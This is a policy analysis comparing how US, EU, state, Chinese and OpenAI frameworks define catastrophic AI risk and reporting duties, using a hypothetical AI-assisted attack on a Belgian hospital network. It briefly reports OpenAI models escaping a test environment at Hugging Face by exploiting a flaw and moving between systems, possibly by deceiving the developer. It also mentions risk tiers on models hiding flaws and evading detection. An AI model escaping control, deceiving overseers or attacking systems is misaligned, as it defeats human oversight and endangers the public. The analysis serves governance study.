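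A company cannot know what a model will be able to do before training it, so the order also set reporting thresholds based on the amount of computing used in training. Until the Department of Commerce set its own technical conditions, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order did not set a similarly reduced threshold for models that specialised in hacking.

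The reports covered training plans, who held the finished model, how they protected it from theft, and the results of red teaming. Until NIST published guidance on red teaming, companies had to include any results they had on biological weapons, software flaws and exploits, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication. Unlike the order's definition, this list omits chemical and nuclear weapons and includes influencing events.

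The order told the Department of Commerce to propose a separate reporting duty for cyber misuse. Cloud companies would have to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in malicious cyber activity.

The label "dual-use" did little to distinguish some foundation models from others. In a report on openly available models, NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, treated "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms, while noting that some foundation models may have no dual-use abilities.

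President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another order that month directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the rescinded order (Federal Register, 2025).

### What US agencies use now

After the order ended, the definition remained for a while in a NIST draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). These voluntary guidelines cover deliberate misuse but not accidents. They have separate appendices for cyber misuse and for chemical and biological misuse, and they also count sexual images of children and fake intimate images of real people as misuse. The consultation closed in March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse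 risk* (2025) lists the review of responses as the latest step. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version.

The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because a presidential order renamed AI "super intelligence" in federal use, as Dinner (2026) describes in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*. CAISSI has no counterpart to the old definition. On its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it says it focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These examples leave out the evasion of human control. They also leave out nuclear and radiological weapons, perhaps because CAISSI leads only unclassified evaluations.

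CAISSI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, often of models with reduced safeguards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by early November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Later that month, it asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

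Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a narrower category, the "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their cyber abilities. Under this test, a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

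The order asks developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners. It explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the administration finalised the details in August but had not published them by 10 September. A month later, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Outsiders therefore know that the federal category concerns cyber, but they do not know its threshold.

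### Four systemic risks in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how a developer can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

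The code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN | Making attacks or accidents easier, or worse, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, by lowering the barriers for attackers or increasing the damage they can do |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers |
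| Loss of control | People losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model |

The developer has to take much the same steps for all four:

1. Describe how the model could lead to the harm, gather outside evidence and test the model.
2. Set measurable risk tiers, compare the model with them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
3. Add safeguards, and protect the model from theft.
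4. Send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market.
5. Keep monitoring the model after release, and report serious incidents.

Under the code, a developer may not go ahead if it finds a risk unacceptable, but the developer decides what level of risk is unacceptable.

Besides the four named risks, signatories must look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, public security and fundamental rights. A company that found its model could break widely used encryption would therefore have to consider that risk even if it decided that a mathematical result did not count as "cyber offence".

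### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), developers must publish a safety framework and reports on their models, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents, and protect whistleblowers. The heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Roughly five to eight companies meet both conditions, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*.

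The text, which AGORA reproduces as *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that this harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things:

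- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 requires both the harm and the act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as alternatives, which makes the law look far broader than it is. Under that reading, any autonomous cyberattack would count as a catastrophe, even one that did little damage.

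California treats cyber and CBRN differently within this definition. If a person kills a hundred people with a nerve agent, expert advice from a model is enough to meet the definition. If the person kills them by hacking a power grid, the model must have carried out the attack with no meaningful human involvement. The law does not say how much involvement is meaningful. In most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's misuse report, for example, people still chose the targets, and a prosecutor and a developer could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as meaningful involvement.

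New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a CBRN weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. If a human did the harm, the developer was responsible only if, among other conditions, that person's conduct was a foreseeable "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments brought the law much closer to California's, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

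| Text | What makes a cyberattack count | How much harm it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | The model can automate finding and exploiting flaws | "Serious risk", with no figure |
| Executive Order 14409 | The model's score on a classified benchmark | None |
| EU code | The model helps attackers or makes their attacks worse | "Large-scale", with no figure |
| California | The model acts without meaningful human oversight | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |
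| New York, as passed in June 2025 | The model acts without meaningful human intervention | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion |

Under the US state laws, a cyberattack must meet criteria for both autonomy and damage. The EU code's criterion is how much the model helps people carry out attacks, and the two federal orders are based only on the model's ability.

### How OpenAI fits three categories into four

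OpenAI sells its models in both California and the EU, so it wrote one document for both, the Frontier Governance Framework. The company's own Preparedness Framework has three tracked categories. The legal document has the EU's four risks, and OpenAI fills them as follows:

| Legal category | Nearest category in OpenAI's own framework | Risk tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Cybersecurity | Three |
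| CBRN | Biology and chemistry | Three, but the upper two mention only chemical and biological threats |
| Harmful manipulation | None, since OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 | None yet |
| Loss of control | AI self-improvement | Three, mostly exploratory |

The cyber categories match almost exactly. The CBRN category matches less closely, because its name includes nuclear and radiological weapons but its upper tiers do not. OpenAI again cites the secrecy around nuclear weapons. Loss of control is a much wider category than self-improvement. Its tiers cover, for example, whether a model can hide software flaws from expert reviewers or avoid detection while carrying out a long plan.

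Where the two laws define a risk differently, OpenAI mostly combines them. Its definition of cyber offence follows the EU code closely, so it includes attacks that people direct. It puts California's list of autonomous crimes, from murder to theft, under loss of control. But OpenAI's main threshold for severe harm is more than 50 "fatalities", while California's also includes serious injuries. A gas leak that blinded 200 people and killed nobody would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's stated one, although OpenAI presents its figures as only part of what severe harm includes.

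OpenAI's own framework requires a halt to development at the Critical level. Under the legal framework, OpenAI instead delays deployment if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, until it has added enough safeguards. Most of its other duties under the legal framework are paperwork. OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year, publishes material changes within 30 days, and decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models in the EU need updating.

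Manipulation is the category where the law has clearly changed what OpenAI tracks. But the company thinks monitoring after release will work better than testing beforehand, and a category without tiers may not change its behaviour much.

### Two deaths in a hospital network

Suppose a gang subscribes to a frontier model from a large Californian developer and uses it against a hospital network in Belgium. Gang members pick the target and approve each stage, while the model finds a way in and writes the malware. Doctors cannot open patients' records for two weeks. Two patients die because their care is delayed, and the network loses $300 million.

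The developer would not have to report this attack in California. Two deaths and $300 million in losses are well below the thresholds for catastrophic risk, and people directed the attack throughout. That would remain true even if losses reached $1.2 billion, so the attack would still not meet the autonomy requirement. Much of the loss might not count anyway, because the final law refers only to damage to property or its loss, which may well exclude a hospital's lost income. An earlier draft of the bill, as the State Assembly analysed it, covered damage to "rights in money or property" and set the threshold at 100 people. New York's law would probably give the same result.

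In the EU, the developer would have to report the attack. Under the AI Act, a death is a serious incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines serious incidents only for AI "systems", meaning products ready for use, and not for the general-purpose models inside them. The code of practice closes much of this gap for its signatories, who must send a first report within ten days of learning that their model was involved in a death, or within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The hospitals recovered after two weeks, so the ten-day deadline probably applies. The developer would then have to consider whether its reasons for accepting the model's cyber risk still held.

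Changing how the gang got the model, or who was in charge, changes the answer in California even though the same two patients die:

| What happened | California | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Gang members direct a model they subscribe to | No report | Within 10 days |
| The gang gives one instruction, the model does the rest, and property losses reach $1.2 billion | Within 15 days | Within 10 days |
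| The model escapes a test and attacks the hospitals on its own | Within 15 days | Within 10 days |
| The gang steals the model from the developer and runs it | Within 15 days | Within 5 days for the theft, 10 for the deaths |

California requires developers to report the theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, if it causes even a single injury. High thresholds for harm apply only to ordinary misuse by customers. In the terms of the risk taxonomies, the law is stricter about malicious abuse and malfunction than about malicious use. This is defensible because developers have more control over their own security than over their customers. But reporting an attack is not an admission of fault, and the high thresholds mean that the state learns less about misuse.

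The deadlines also depend on the developer finding out about the attack. The gang is unlikely to tell the developer, and investigators in Belgium may not discover which model wrote the malware. The hospitals would have their own duties under cybersecurity and data protection law, but those laws were not written to record whether AI was involved.

Criminal law does not depend on any of these thresholds. Breaking into the hospitals' computers is a crime regardless of how much damage it causes or who wrote the code. Executive Order 14409 directs the US Attorney General to prioritise cases in which someone uses AI to break into computers. That instruction covers the gang's attack but does not require the developer to do anything.

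The same definitions can be applied to the July break-in at Hugging Face. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts how OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw, gained wider privileges and moved between systems. This looks like the kind of cyberattack California's definition describes, one without meaningful human oversight. But nobody was hurt and the losses were far below $1 billion, so it was not a catastrophe under the law. It could still count as a critical safety incident if the models deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and so showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether their route out of the test environment involved deception.

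### China's lists

China's best-known list of AI risks is in the *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), a guidance document from the national standards committee TC260. Its entry on the misuse of dual-use technologies covers help for non-experts with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and the design of cyber weapons that find and exploit flaws automatically. Apart from the missiles, the wording is very close to that of Executive Order 14110, but the Chinese text goes further by calling such code a weapon and listing it in the same entry as the other weapons. A second version, from 2025, sorts risks into those from the technology itself, those from its use, and wider effects on society.

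The categories that directly affect Chinese developers mostly concern content. A company that offers a chatbot to the public must first assess the chatbot's security, and the standard for these assessments lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values". Others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights, but no group is specifically for weapons.

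In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one of the aims, and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

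The draft classifies exports by technology and by how the technology leaves the country, so it resembles the Wassenaar controls more than a taxonomy of harms. Exporters would need a licence to run a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or an app. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers is also exempt. These exceptions make sense for trade but are poorly suited to preventing misuse. The gang in the hospital example could use a Chinese model through its website, or download an open one, without any exporter needing a licence. British officials have already found attackers using cheap open models.

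### Proposals in Congress

The United States does not yet have a federal equivalent of California's statute. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals from early December. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Federal proposals differ over what should trigger government action. For Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the trigger is the release of an advanced model, which would require prior approval. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act includes evaluations but sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would make accidents a separate legal category and cover a case like Hugging Face whether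 or not anyone had died. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, a power not tied to any particular kind of misuse.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems for the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control and "weaponization by adversaries". Weaponization could include both malware and pathogens, so evaluators would have to make distinctions that other laws spell out.

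### Do fixed lists do more harm than good?

Critics of legal lists say that they age quickly and draw attention away from whatever they leave out. Both complaints have some support.

The numerical thresholds have aged worse than the categories of harm. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a limit of 10^26 operations misses more of them over time. NIST's 2025 draft already warned that computing power and model size are imprecise guides to ability and have an uncertain relationship to misuse. The CBRN and cyber examples of 2023 still describe what governments worry about most, although their drafters do not seem to have had flaws in the mathematics of encryption in mind.

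The claim about attention is also plausible, because companies build tests for the risks that a regulator will ask about. The EU's four named risks and California's definition omit fraud, surveillance and autonomous weapons, except that California includes very large thefts by a model acting alone. In OpenAI's case, however, a legal list drew at least some attention to manipulation, which the company had left out of its own framework.

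The reply is that a duty needs a definite trigger, because a developer has to know on which day the 15 days begin and a court has to be able to tell whether the developer missed the deadline. Events in the United States in 2026 show what can happen without one. In June the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suggests that a feud with Anthropic may have mattered more than the model's abilities. There is no published threshold against which people outside the government could check this. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the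 framework that followed voluntary "in name only". A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) notes that there are also no published criteria for which companies may become trusted partners.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. This would solve the problem of compute limits becoming outdated, and California's revenue test is a step in that direction. But this approach determines only who has duties, so the law would still have to list the attacks that a large developer must report.

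*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine four broad areas: intentional misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors could adjust the scope as new problems appeared, and would be more likely to notice something like the encryption flaws than a company working through a list of four risks. But a broad area such as "intentional misuse" is too vague to justify a fine, because almost any crime involving a chatbot would fit.

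The reply is convincing for fines and for orders to withhold a model, where a company can lose a great deal if it guesses wrong. It is much weaker for the duty to look for risks, because that duty works better without a closed list. The EU code separates the two fairly well, by naming four risks that everyone must assess and requiring a search for others. California does less to keep its list current. Its technology department must regularly recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, but not the definition of catastrophic risk.

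Reporting rules fall somewhere in between. They need a clear trigger, but it does not have to be a catastrophe. A threshold of one death is as clear as a threshold of 51, and under it California would have learned about the hospital case.
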